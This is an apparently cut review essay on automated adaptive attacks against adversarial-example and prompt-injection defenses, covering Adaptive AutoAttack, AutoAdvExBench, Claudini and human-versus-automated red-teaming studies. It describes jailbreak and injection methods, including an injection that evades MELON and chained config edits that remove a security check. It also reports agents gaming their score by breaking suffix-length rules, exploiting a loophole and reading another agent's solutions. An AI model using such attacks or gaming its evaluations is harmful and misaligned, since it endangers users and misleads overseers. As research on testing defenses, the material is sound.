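Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts keep making the same few kinds of change to existing attacks. They took the common techniques out of published attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues, and wrote them as parts that a program can combine. Their tool is called Adaptive AutoAttack. (A tool with almost the same name, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, adapts much less. It learns good starting points for each model and stops working on images that look too hard.)

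A small grammar defines which attacks the program can build. The simplest attack is a base attack with its settings and a loss. The program can then randomize it, repeat it, average its gradients over several runs, give it a time limit or follow it with another attack. The eight base attacks include plain PGD, the attacks in AutoAttack, and NES, which estimates the gradient by sampling points around the image. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept some outdated attacks, because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that catches strong ones.

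The program builds the loss from a separate grammar. It chooses one of five formulas, applies it to either the logits or the probabilities, and targets either any wrong class or a particular one. One of the formulas is logit matching, which defeated the detector in *The Odds are Odd*.

Finally, the program can change the network it takes gradients from. It can delete any layer whose output has the same shape as its input, or keep the layer and replace only its backward pass. The replacement is the identity function or one of two small networks trained to imitate the layer.

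For a rough idea of the size of this space, take the eight base attacks, five losses, two goals, two output types and four surrogates (the original backward pass and its three replacements):

$$8 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 640$$

Not all 640 combinations are usable, since cross-entropy works only on probabilities and some base attacks can only use their own loss. But the count excludes numerical settings. PGD may take 20 to 200 steps, average up to 40 gradients and repeat up to ten times, which gives 72,400 versions of a single combination, not counting different step sizes. The tool also normally runs three attacks in sequence.

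### How the search works

The program first looks for a surrogate, an altered copy of the network that is easier to attack. It tries each possible backward-pass replacement and then each possible deletion, running the same default attack each time, the improved PGD with cross-entropy. It keeps the copy that helps the attack most. The program uses the surrogate only to make the altered images, which count as successes only if they also fool the original defense.

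Thermometer encoding is a good test of this step because in 2018 people had to choose a substitute for it by hand. When Yao and colleagues attacked a network with this encoding, using the identity function as the substitute reduced accuracy to 18.5%. Using a two-layer network trained to imitate the encoding reduced it to 3.7%, so a general-purpose substitute worked in place of one that a person had designed for this defense.

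Next, the program searches for attacks to run on the surrogate. It gives each candidate $a$ a score on a set of images $D$:

$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(c(x) - \lambda\, l_a(x)\big)$$

Here $c(x)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds on image $x$ and 0 if it fails, so its average is the attack success rate. The other term, based on the cross-entropy loss, breaks ties, which are common when the program has tried only a few images.

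The program tests 64 candidates, using a statistical model of earlier trials to suggest promising settings. It tries all 64 on 100 images and keeps the best 16, tries those on 200 images and keeps four, then tries the four on 400 images and keeps one. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 if all 64 candidates were run on the full set of 10,000 images. Any candidate that exceeds a time limit, set between half a second and three seconds per image, gets a score of minus infinity.

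After choosing an attack, the program removes the images that attack fooled and searches again on the rest. Suppose attack A fools 600 of 1,000 images, B fools 580 and C fools 300. A also fools 570 of B's images but only 100 of C's, so A and B together fool 610 images, while A and C fool 800. Because the program searches only the 400 images that A missed, it chooses C second, even though B fools more images overall.

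### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared their tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended classifiers for small colour photographs. To make the comparison fair, they gave AutoAttack backward-pass substitution, because its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on some of the defenses. On 10 of the 24, their tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other 14, the two tools gave about the same robust accuracy, with AutoAttack very slightly ahead on three.

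The top of the 3.0% to 50.8% range comes from a run with eight attacks in sequence; with the usual three, the gain on that defense was 38.1 points. One of the ten defenses is included only because of a run with thirty times the normal time limit. Yao and colleagues built three others themselves by adding known tricks, such as random rotation, to published models.

The tool gained at most 0.08 points on five leading models that rely on improved forms of adversarial training. Nearly all the attacks it found were variations on AutoAttack's own PGD, and Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that their search space limits the tool. The gains may also be small because these models have few weaknesses left to find.

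All experiments ran on one ordinary graphics card. With normal settings, the search took between 40 minutes and about 17 hours per defense, and running the chosen attacks took between 2 minutes and about 8 hours. Tramèr and colleagues needed two months for thirteen defenses, though they also had to work out what was wrong with each one.

On three defenses, the paper compares the tool with attacks designed by people, none of which was in the search space:

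| Defense | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Best expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that rejects images it is unsure of | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector that checks both noise and distance to a boundary | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

On the first defense, the search chose a loss that increases the gap between the two most likely classes, which is close to the objective in the defenders' tailored attack. With eight attacks instead of three, the tool reduced accuracy to 26.87%, below the expert result, although it lacked a backtracking step that the experts used.

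For the second defense, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search space because they consider it the method experts used to break that defense. The search instead built its attack from three runs of Square Attack with different configurations. Tramèr and colleagues beat the third defense by searching along a line between two images. The search space didn't include that method, but the search found a weak version of PGD that often got past the detector because it didn't make the classifier overconfident.

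So a missing part need not stop the search, because another part may have much the same effect. The differences from the expert results also hardly matter for screening, since a defense has clearly failed whether it keeps 3% accuracy or none.

But these comparisons probably overstate how well the method works. Yao and colleagues built the search space by studying published breaks, then tested the method partly on defenses that those breaks had targeted, including thermometer encoding. Removing NES was sensible, but it covers only one case. A stricter test would fix the list of parts first and use only defenses published afterward.

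### What the search cannot find

The clearest failure came from a time limit rather than a missing part. On another test of k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, this time with pixel changes limited to 4 steps instead of 8, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and the search left 63.56%. NES was available, but it was too slow for the limit of one second per image. When Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds, the search chose NES and accuracy fell to 17.70%. The search now took 26 hours and the attack another 38. They list this as a weakness of their method, because the program doesn't weigh an attack's running time against its likely benefit. A person who had looked at the jagged loss would have had reason to suspect that this defense deserved more time, but the search had no such signal.

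The grammar can't express attacks that target a detector. The program takes the detector into account when it scores an attack, but none of the five losses uses a detector's score. However long it runs, the program therefore can't construct the expert attack on the defense with a separate detector for each class. It can break that defense only if some other attack happens to work.

A better search method wouldn't close this gap. Yao and colleagues found that their statistical model for choosing candidates improved results by only 1.3% on average over random selection. When they made the search space four times larger by adding useless attacks and losses, average accuracy under attack across eight defenses rose only from 9.96% to 10.30%. Raising the number of candidates from 64 to 96 brought it back to 9.97%. The program can therefore handle a longer list of parts, but someone has to write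 the missing ones.

Yao and colleagues claim to automate some of the work, mainly the trial and error, and call the discovery of truly new attacks "currently out of reach for fully automated techniques". Their tool can discover that a known idea applies to a new defense, which was a large part of the insight in the 2020 breaks, but it can't come up with an idea outside its search space.

### Have later systems moved the limit?

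For images, AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, remains the usual choice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defense, calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives AutoAttack's fixed settings as one reason for its popularity. A search that gives each defense a different attack is harder to use for ranking defenses.

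Most of the progress has been in attacks on language models, where programs can now add parts to the list themselves. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that searches for recent papers on jailbreaks, picks promising ones and turns each method into code. If a new attack succeeds less than 30% of the time in a first test, the agent revises it. The agent also proposes new combinations of ideas from the papers, and another agent chooses among the attacks using a record of what has worked. The system had a success rate of 82% against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the best rival method, but only 69% against GPT-4o, where a rival reached 76%.

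Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, measured how well agents can do this translation. Their system reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, eight of them from the text of the paper alone. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average and by at most 20. *Paper2Skill* (2026) uses a language model to extract the conditions under which an attack works and the parameters an attacker can vary, the kind of information Yao and colleagues had to work out by hand.

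These systems do much of the work of extending a search space, but the ideas still come mostly from published attacks. In a *Claudini* experiment, the agent Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 (lower is better for the attacker) when it started with 33 published methods, but 2.12 when it started with just one method and internet access. The tuning program Optuna, using the published methods, reached 1.70, which is better than the agent's result with one method.

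With the full library, the agents in *Claudini* did much better than Optuna. But Optuna could only tune one published method at a time, while the agents could merge several, so the experiment doesn't show that they would beat a search like Adaptive AutoAttack's. Most of their gains came from recombining and tuning known methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck attack moving again, and *Claudini* reports no "fundamental algorithmic novelty". The paper suggests that the rule of testing only complete attack runs may be part of the reason.

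Agents are therefore limited to published ideas and some small inventions of their own, rather than to the parts that someone has coded into a search space. *Claudini* and the jailbreak systems mostly test whether an agent can build strong general attacks, and leave open whether it can work out what a particular defense is hiding. Carlini and colleagues test this second question more directly by giving an agent the defense's code and asking for 1,000 altered images, with no list of parts to choose from.

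## Can language-model agents find the insight themselves?

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench from 75 image defenses. Fifty-one are real-world implementations, taken from code that researchers released with 46 papers and that still ran. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course on attacking defenses. The course's creators rewrote these defenses from the literature to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Comparing results on the two sets gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty comes from the defenses and how much from the code around them.

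An agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change them, and it must return 1,000 altered images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy drops below half its accuracy on clean images, so a network that scores 90% has to fall below 45%. This threshold is lenient compared with the expert breaks of 2020, many of which reduced accuracy to 0% or close to it, but a program can check it without human judgment. The agent can also read the paper that describes the defense, but in early experiments this didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

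The conference paper by Carlini and colleagues gives these shares of defenses broken:

| Attacker | Teaching versions (24) | Real code (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 breaks only slightly more of the teaching versions than the older Sonnet 3.5, but its lead is larger on real code, where it breaks about 15 of 51 defenses (30%). The size of that lead is uncertain because the March 2025 preprint reports six successes for Sonnet 3.5 in one place and nine in another (12% or 18%). If six is correct, Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many.

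Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and o1 broke no defenses when simply asked for an attack, even with eight attempts per defense. When they could see the output of their code and rewrite it up to 30 times, each broke between one and three. Carlini and colleagues also adapted general-purpose coding agents, with little success, and then wrote an agent specifically for attacking defenses, which leads the model through the steps a human attacker would follow. The results in the table were therefore obtained with human guidance about how to approach an attack, but none about any particular defense.

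### Where the agent got stuck

The agent must get the defense running, make it produce gradients, take one step along the gradient to check that the direction is useful, and then repeat that step many times, which amounts to PGD. Sonnet 3.7, the best model on real code in the preprint, got this far:

| Step | Defenses, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense as a function from images to class probabilities | 31 |
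| Get usable gradients from that function | 22 |
| Succeed with a single-step attack | 13 |
| Succeed with the full attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before any attack had begun. Many defenses alter the image in complicated plain Python code, and the agent couldn't turn this into operations that a neural-network library can handle. For some randomized defenses, it wrote a correct version but didn't recognize it as correct, because the outputs didn't match the original exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. These are programming failures, and Opus 4's better score on real code suggests that newer models have fewer of them.

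The other 20 failures look more like missing insight. In nine cases, the agent got no usable gradient, nearly always because the defense contained a non-differentiable component with no obvious substitute. Athalye and colleagues had worked out replacements for such components by hand. In another nine, the agent had gradients, but they did not give the attack a useful direction. For one of these defenses, it had written its own gradient for a difficult operation, using just the sum of the input pixels. The gradient was no longer zero, but it had nothing to do with what would fool the classifier. A single step worked against the last two defenses, but the full attack did not. According to the preprint, the model never correctly identified a fix when following the gradient led to no adversarial examples.

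The even split between coding and insight is only approximate. Carlini and colleagues call their judgments about the intermediate steps subjective, and a defense that the agent couldn't run might still have stopped it at a later step. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't help. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini managed three full attacks each, and when o3-mini gave Sonnet 3.5 advice after every five actions, the success rate fell.

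Some of the 51 defenses may also be impossible to break by this standard. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, has 85.4% accuracy on clean images, so an attacker has to get it below 42.7%. The best agent only reduced it to 57.2%, and even the strongest possible attack may not get it much lower. Several other entries are variations on adversarial training with similar results. If eight of the 51 can't be broken, the 19 or so that the strongest combination broke would be 44% of the breakable defenses, compared with 37% of all 51.

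### Defenses that experts had already broken

Six of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 are in the benchmark, so for these, at least, nobody has to wonder whether a successful attack exists. The agents in the preprint broke two of the six. Here are four of them, with the accuracy left by the best agent and by the experts:

| Defense | Clean images | Best agent | Experts |
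|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | under 1% |
| Strings of zeros and ones (Verma and Swami) | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Vote among three networks | 73.9% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| Detector that checks noise and distance to a boundary | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |

The networks and settings may differ from those used in 2020, and Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses. Still, the vote among three networks reflects badly on the agents, because Tramèr and colleagues beat it with their first attempt, which averaged the three networks' probabilities and needed very little insight.

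The agents look much better on k-winners-take-all. Four models broke this defense, which the experts had needed a plot of the loss and two million altered copies of each image to break. But a low score doesn't prove that any of the models understood why the gradients were useless. Searching without gradients is enough to break many defenses, as the preprint acknowledges, and Yao and colleagues had already made substantial progress against this one with random search.

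A model may also have read the experts' attack during training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the scores much, because success didn't rise significantly even when they gave the agent the earlier attack paper. The agents of early 2025 mostly couldn't use an expert's explanation of the weakness.

The three benchmark entries for Sabre presumably match the three releases that Carlini broke by hand. Sonnet 3.7 cut the first from 99.8% to 3.1% and the third from 87.9% to 18.6%, but no agent got the second below 99.2%. If the numbering matches, the second entry is the release with a rounding step. The attacker had to replace that step's gradient, which Carlini did with a one-line fix.

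Running an agent on all 75 defenses took between 24 and 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defense. Sonnet 3.5 was the cheapest model at $0.51 per defense, and o1 the most expensive at $3.74. On the 51 real defenses, o1 therefore cost about $190 for three breaks, while Sonnet 3.5 cost about $26 for at least six. At these prices, even a low success rate makes the agents useful for screening.

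The scores are old, though. The public log of the runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Sonnet 3.7, and even Opus 4 dates from May 2025.

### Agents that improve general attacks

*Claudini* sets agents a different problem. They start with a library of 33 published attacks on language models and try to write a better attack algorithm. Each algorithm searches for a suffix, a short run of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model produce a chosen output when the attacker adds it to a prompt. Averaged over the tokens of that output, the loss to be lowered is

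$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the suffix, $c(x)$ is the whole prompt including the suffix, and $t_1$ to $t_T$ are the target tokens the attacker wants. The model gives each target token a probability $p$, based on everything before it. At a loss of 0, the model is certain to produce all of them. A loss of 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 89% per token, and a loss of 2.12 to about 12%.

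In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack succeeded on 48% of these, while the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The agent's gain came from better generalization. On the original query, the published attack reached a lower loss than the 80% algorithm (0.02 against 0.13), but on the new queries its loss was higher (0.91 against 0.23).

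These figures have changed between versions of *Claudini*. An earlier abstract reported up to 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing methods. The agent's lead in percentage points is about the same in the latest version, but the ratio of its result to the best existing method's has fallen from four to less than two. An appendix in the latest version still lists 40% for the algorithm that scores 75% in the main results.

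In the other main result, algorithms from Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6 made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, print the attacker's chosen word on all 50 test instructions. The best published attack succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, by trying to make those models output strings of random tokens.

The most informative evidence of how much the agents invented is the test without the library, in which both had only internet access and GCG, a standard attack from 2023 that uses gradients to propose token replacements. Opus 4.6 stopped at a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library, and GPT-5.5 stopped at 6.03, compared with 1.06. Opus 4.6 went online to find another published attack and download the small helper model it needs, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

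With the library, Opus 4.6's best design combined two published techniques, and 46 variants of it changed only the settings. Kimi K2.6 independently combined the same two. Two human teams found the same attack on *The Odds are Odd*, which suggested that anyone who looked closely could find it. The same is probably true of the agents' design.

One of the few new mechanisms replaces some tokens at random when a search stops improving, then continues from there. The algorithm that reached 80% alternates local search with such random changes, a procedure optimization researchers have used for decades. Another algorithm changes two tokens at a time for most of the run and one at a time near the end. These ideas are sensible and they worked, but none came from discovering why a particular defense holds.

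### Gaming the score

An agent told to lower a number may do so in ways the researchers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. In the first run against the safety filter, Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements at about version 95. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each run from the previous run's best suffix. The loss on its one training query fell to 0.028, but the algorithms were no better on new queries.

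GPT-5.5 found a loophole in the random-token task after only eight attempts. The suffix had room for 15 tokens and the target had only 10, so the algorithm could start with the target already written into the suffix. This brought the loss on new targets down to 0.04, the lowest of any agent. The trick broke no rule and took some cleverness, but it was an insight into the test. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the same algorithm did worse than the tuned published attacks.

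The loop could run unattended for hours, but people still had to monitor it and step in several times. The researchers told GPT-5.5 not to use the loophole and left that version out of the main comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5's agent found that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, read its solutions and started building on them. The researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point. They also switched the model under attack whenever progress stalled. Before the runs, they had put all 33 published attacks into a common form.

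Reward hacking is easier to contain when the final score is hard to fake, as in AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether altered images fool the defense while staying within the perturbation limit. Intermediate goals are riskier because an agent whose goal is a usable gradient can produce one that is merely nonzero, such as the gradient of the sum of the pixels.

### Making the agent explain itself

*Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, because its agents could test only complete attacks. Later work suggests that the design of the loop matters. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) made Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 state why an attack should work before writing it.

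One part of the system proposes a weakness, the condition that makes it possible, and an observation that would prove the explanation wrong. Another part then designs the attack. After the run, a third part reads the target's actions and decides whether they confirm the explanation, refute it or leave it open. An attack that succeeds for some other reason doesn't count as confirmation. An explanation enters the permanent collection once it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and also satisfies

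$$\frac{n_{\text{conf}} + 1}{n_{\text{obs}} + 2} \ge 0.6$$

where $n_{\text{conf}}$ is the number of confirmations and $n_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, or 0.67, and pass. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, and fail.

The targets were coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running three Chinese models. In one example, the attacker asks for a series of routine edits to a configuration file. Each edit is harmless, but together they remove a security check. The example is useful because it reveals a general weakness in the target, which judges each step separately. Mao and colleagues collected 117 explanations of this kind, then allowed a single attack on each new case, with no further search. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method.

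Some of that lead may come from the models, since the rival methods developed their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max rather than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. On one of the three benchmarks, the benchmark's own attacks did slightly better than the new system. Two other results are more convincing. Every ten rounds, a separate critic checked the explanations for reward hacking and weak reasoning. Removing the critic barely changed success during development, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but reduced success on new cases by 17.78 percentage points.

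Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the targets. Removing the conditions that the explanations named lowered attack success on one benchmark by 41.11 points and worked better than the strongest general-purpose defense they tried. The repairs worked, so the agents had evidently understood something about why the attacks succeeded. However, the attacker in this study couldn't see the target's internals or safety logic, so the agents had not been reading a defense's code to look for a hidden fault.

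### Should surviving such an agent be the minimum?

*Claudini* proposes agent-driven attacks as the minimum test for any new defense. If a defense fails, "its robustness claims are not credible". The argument holds even if an agent only recombines old attacks, because such an agent already beats the untuned versions that defenders tend to use and is cheap enough to run on every defense. The agents in *Claudini* ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, although each run also used five data-center graphics cards.

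The proposal does not define what counts as surviving. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a new defense against prompt injection this way. The defense limits how much each part of the model can draw on untrusted text, such as a web page, when the model responds to the user. They had GPT-5.6-Sol spend 50 rounds improving the best attack from *Claudini* against this defense, using six development cases. The resulting attack succeeded on three of the six.

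The researchers then ran this attack on 200 other cases. It succeeded against the new defense 50% of the time, but needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model or a rival defense. Shilov and colleagues present this as greater robustness, which is fair as a comparison. But if the standard is withstanding the attack, a defense that fails half the time against an attacker with three times the computation has not clearly met it. Athalye and colleagues had objected years earlier to counting a defense as more robust because it takes longer to attack.

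The same paper tests a second automated attack, RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding the ones that work. During training against the new defense on one model, only 3.2% of its attempts worked. The trained attacker then succeeded on 3% of new cases, while one trained against a different defense succeeded on 10%. Shilov and colleagues think the successes were too rare to learn from. Even with so few successes, a person could still read the defense's code and reason about it, and so could an agent allowed to do more than maximize its score.

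The defenders ran these tests. Several of them also wrote *Claudini* and know the attack better than almost anyone, but they were testing their own defense, and fifty rounds on six cases is not a large effort.

Defenders can also decide that a test isn't worth reporting. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language-model agents, tried *AutoDojo* but left it out of the main stress tests because it provided "little additional attack pressure" beyond the original attacks. The paper notes that this may hold only for the model it used. *AutoDojo* is designed to be cheap to run and makes few queries, so the result is not very surprising. A minimum standard would need to specify how strong the attacker must be, or defenders could meet it with an agent that happens to be weak against their system. Even then it would remain a minimum, because expert humans still routinely outdo automated attacks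 on language models, as Nasr and colleagues observed.

### Can a machine come up with a new attack?

Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that truly new attacks were "currently" out of reach for full automation. They were judging programs that could only choose from a list. As a general claim about machines, their statement no longer holds. *Claudini* cites AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite code to raise a score. AlphaEvolve produced new scientific results that others could verify, including a new algorithm for multiplying matrices.

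*Claudini* applies the same template to attacks. If its agents mostly recombined old methods, this is probably not because machines can't invent algorithms at all.

But matrix multiplication is a precisely defined problem. Much of the work in breaking a defense is defining the problem, which means finding out which part of the code matters, whether the objective rewards the right image, and whether the evaluation contains a bug. On 20 defenses, Sonnet 3.7 failed before it had a working function to attack. A failed attack also seldom reveals which of its assumptions was wrong, and the attacker may be looking for adversarial examples that don't exist.

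These differences make AlphaEvolve's success weak evidence about how often an agent would break a given defense for a few dollars. The 2025 scores don't settle that for current agents either, because they come from older models. A direct test would be to give a current model the roughly 32 real defenses that the strongest combination of agents failed to break. The vote among three networks would be a good first target, because experts have already shown that a simple attack defeats it.

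## Do human attackers still find what automated ones miss?

Programs are far better than people at finding adversarial images, but people have often been better at attacking language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attributed the human experts' advantage to creative trial and error.

One reason is that text is discrete. A gradient attack finds a direction in the numbers that represent words inside the model, then jumps to the nearest real token, which can lose most of the expected improvement. In its standard form, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted GCG to language models that use tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) cites those results as evidence that such methods work less well on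 larger and newer models.

Success is also harder to score. An email assistant either sends the attacker's message or doesn't, and a program that learns only "yes" or "no" gets little information about how to improve. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. But scoring can lead to reward hacking. In one of their experiments, the score depended on how likely the model was to produce a target phrase, and the attacking program learned to repeat a string many times.

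A person can read the model's reply, guess why it refused and reword the request. People are also used to persuading others in writing, but they have no intuition for pixel values.

### Five hundred people and one search program

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) attacked twelve defenses of four types. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. The study used four types of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. All four follow the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the best and trying again.

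The researchers used gradient-based attacks on only one defense. They attacked that defense and three others with reinforcement learning, in which a language model made five successive attempts at each case and was then trained towards the attempts that scored well. They tested the remaining eight defenses with both automated search and human attackers. In the search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, producing eight new versions at a time, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again.

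The search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded on 20 of them (69%), while the competition's participants collectively succeeded on all 29.

This compares a crowd with a single run of one program. If each of $n$ attackers breaks a scenario with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Two hundred people with a 2% chance each would break the scenario 98% of the time. By the same formula, an automated search that succeeds 69% of the time would have a 90% chance of at least one success in two runs and 97% in three. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the search's failures weren't spread evenly. In the full set of tests, the search broke every scenario on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75% on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so some of its failures had more to do with the model than with any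 defense. Still, Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect restarting the search to help considerably.

Individual participants did much worse than the crowd. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75% of them, one or two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

Automated attacks can also benefit from using several attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading language models attack the same 21 scenarios. Together, the models found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone. Some of the crowd's advantage therefore comes simply from combining attackers that take different approaches.

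The competition favored the program in other ways. Participants saw a made-up name for each model and didn't know that a defense might be present. When the program attacked a filter, it got the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful injection, so some participants may have spent their time trimming attacks that already worked.

Counting successes per submission doesn't solve the problem. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the Spotlighting defense and 43.7% succeeded with it. The defense may have made attacks easier, but it's at least as likely that different people were submitting, or that they had already practiced on the undefended version.

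The automated attacks also had human help. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. For reinforcement learning, they wrote a separate scoring rule for each defense and gave the attacking model the methods section of the defense's paper. The rule for one defense, Data Sentinel, added two terms and gave the second a weight of 1.5. Tramèr and colleagues had this sort of tailoring in mind when they said adaptive attacks could not be automated.

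The participants did not knowingly do any such tailoring. They broke all 29 scenarios without being told what the defense was, so their success is weak evidence that a break needs defense-specific insight, and better evidence that many people trying many wordings will find one that works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of any defense, which would better test what insight adds.

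### A program that knows the defense

MELON, one of the twelve defenses, runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from text in the tool output rather than from the user, so MELON flags an injection.

The search first ran without information about how MELON works, and it still succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model. By chance, it had found injections that worked in the normal run but had no effect in the second. When the researchers gave it the MELON paper and code, the automated search soon found a weakness specific to this defense, using injections that told the model to behave differently if it was summarizing. Its success rate rose to 95%.

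Something similar happened with Data Sentinel, which checks whether incoming text can distract a second model from repeating a secret key. The reinforcement-learning attacker improved gradually against other defenses, but here it scored badly until it found a few examples that partly worked. It then quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of how the defense works.

### Two earlier studies with opposite results

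Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found a much larger lead for human attackers. They used experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer from a defended model through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 requests, and human reviewers and a language model checked the results.

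Li and colleagues compared the human attackers with six automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. On three open defenses, the humans' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. Where the gap was widest, the humans succeeded on 75.4% of requests and the six attacks together on 10.0%, according to figures quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026).

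But the humans could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison. They left out Crescendo, an existing multi-turn attack close to their own setup, because its code wasn't available yet. The humans' advantage may therefore come from using multiple turns, from being better attackers than the programs, or from both, and the study's design can't separate these explanations.

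Later results suggest that the number of rounds matters a good deal. Jain and colleagues' automated attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when given 15 rounds. The attacker could learn from each reply, but the defending model forgot everything after each one, so the rounds didn't form a conversation.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover knowledge about biology from a model trained to forget it. The humans again did better than the six automated attacks combined, this time by 25.6 points, but they spent 240 hours on 43 questions and succeeded less often than against any of the other defenses. The researchers suspect that the humans were held back because most had no background in biology. Attackers who can get around a refusal can apparently still fail if they can't tell which technical details are missing from an answer.

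However, data from Crucible, a public site where people practice attacking language models, favor automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. It counted each user's work on one challenge as one case. Users who automated at least some of their attempts succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

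Users chose their own method, though, and people who can write a script to attack a model probably know more about the subject and may also be more persistent. Suppose skilled users solve 75% of challenges and beginners 45%, whichever method they use. If 80% of those who automate are skilled and only 10% of the others are, the automated group will solve 69% and the manual group 48%. These invented figures are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that automation makes no difference.

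How Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions adds to the problem. They began by labeling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly mostly count as manual failures. Language models judged many of the unclear cases. The paper acknowledges that this probably labeled some regular human typing as automated.

Of the 347 user-challenge pairs that used any automation, more than half (187) also used manual work, and the other 160 used only automation. The success rate was 76.9% for the purely automated pairs and 63.1% for the mixed ones. Users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand on a hard challenge, so this difference does not establish that manual work lowered the success rate.

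Even purely automated attacks on Crucible usually use a program that a user wrote or adapted for the challenge. This is closer to an expert using good tools than to a program attacking a new defense unaided. The data support giving human attackers better software, but provide little evidence about whether software can replace them. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful users who worked by hand were about five times faster.

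### Stronger attackers in 2026

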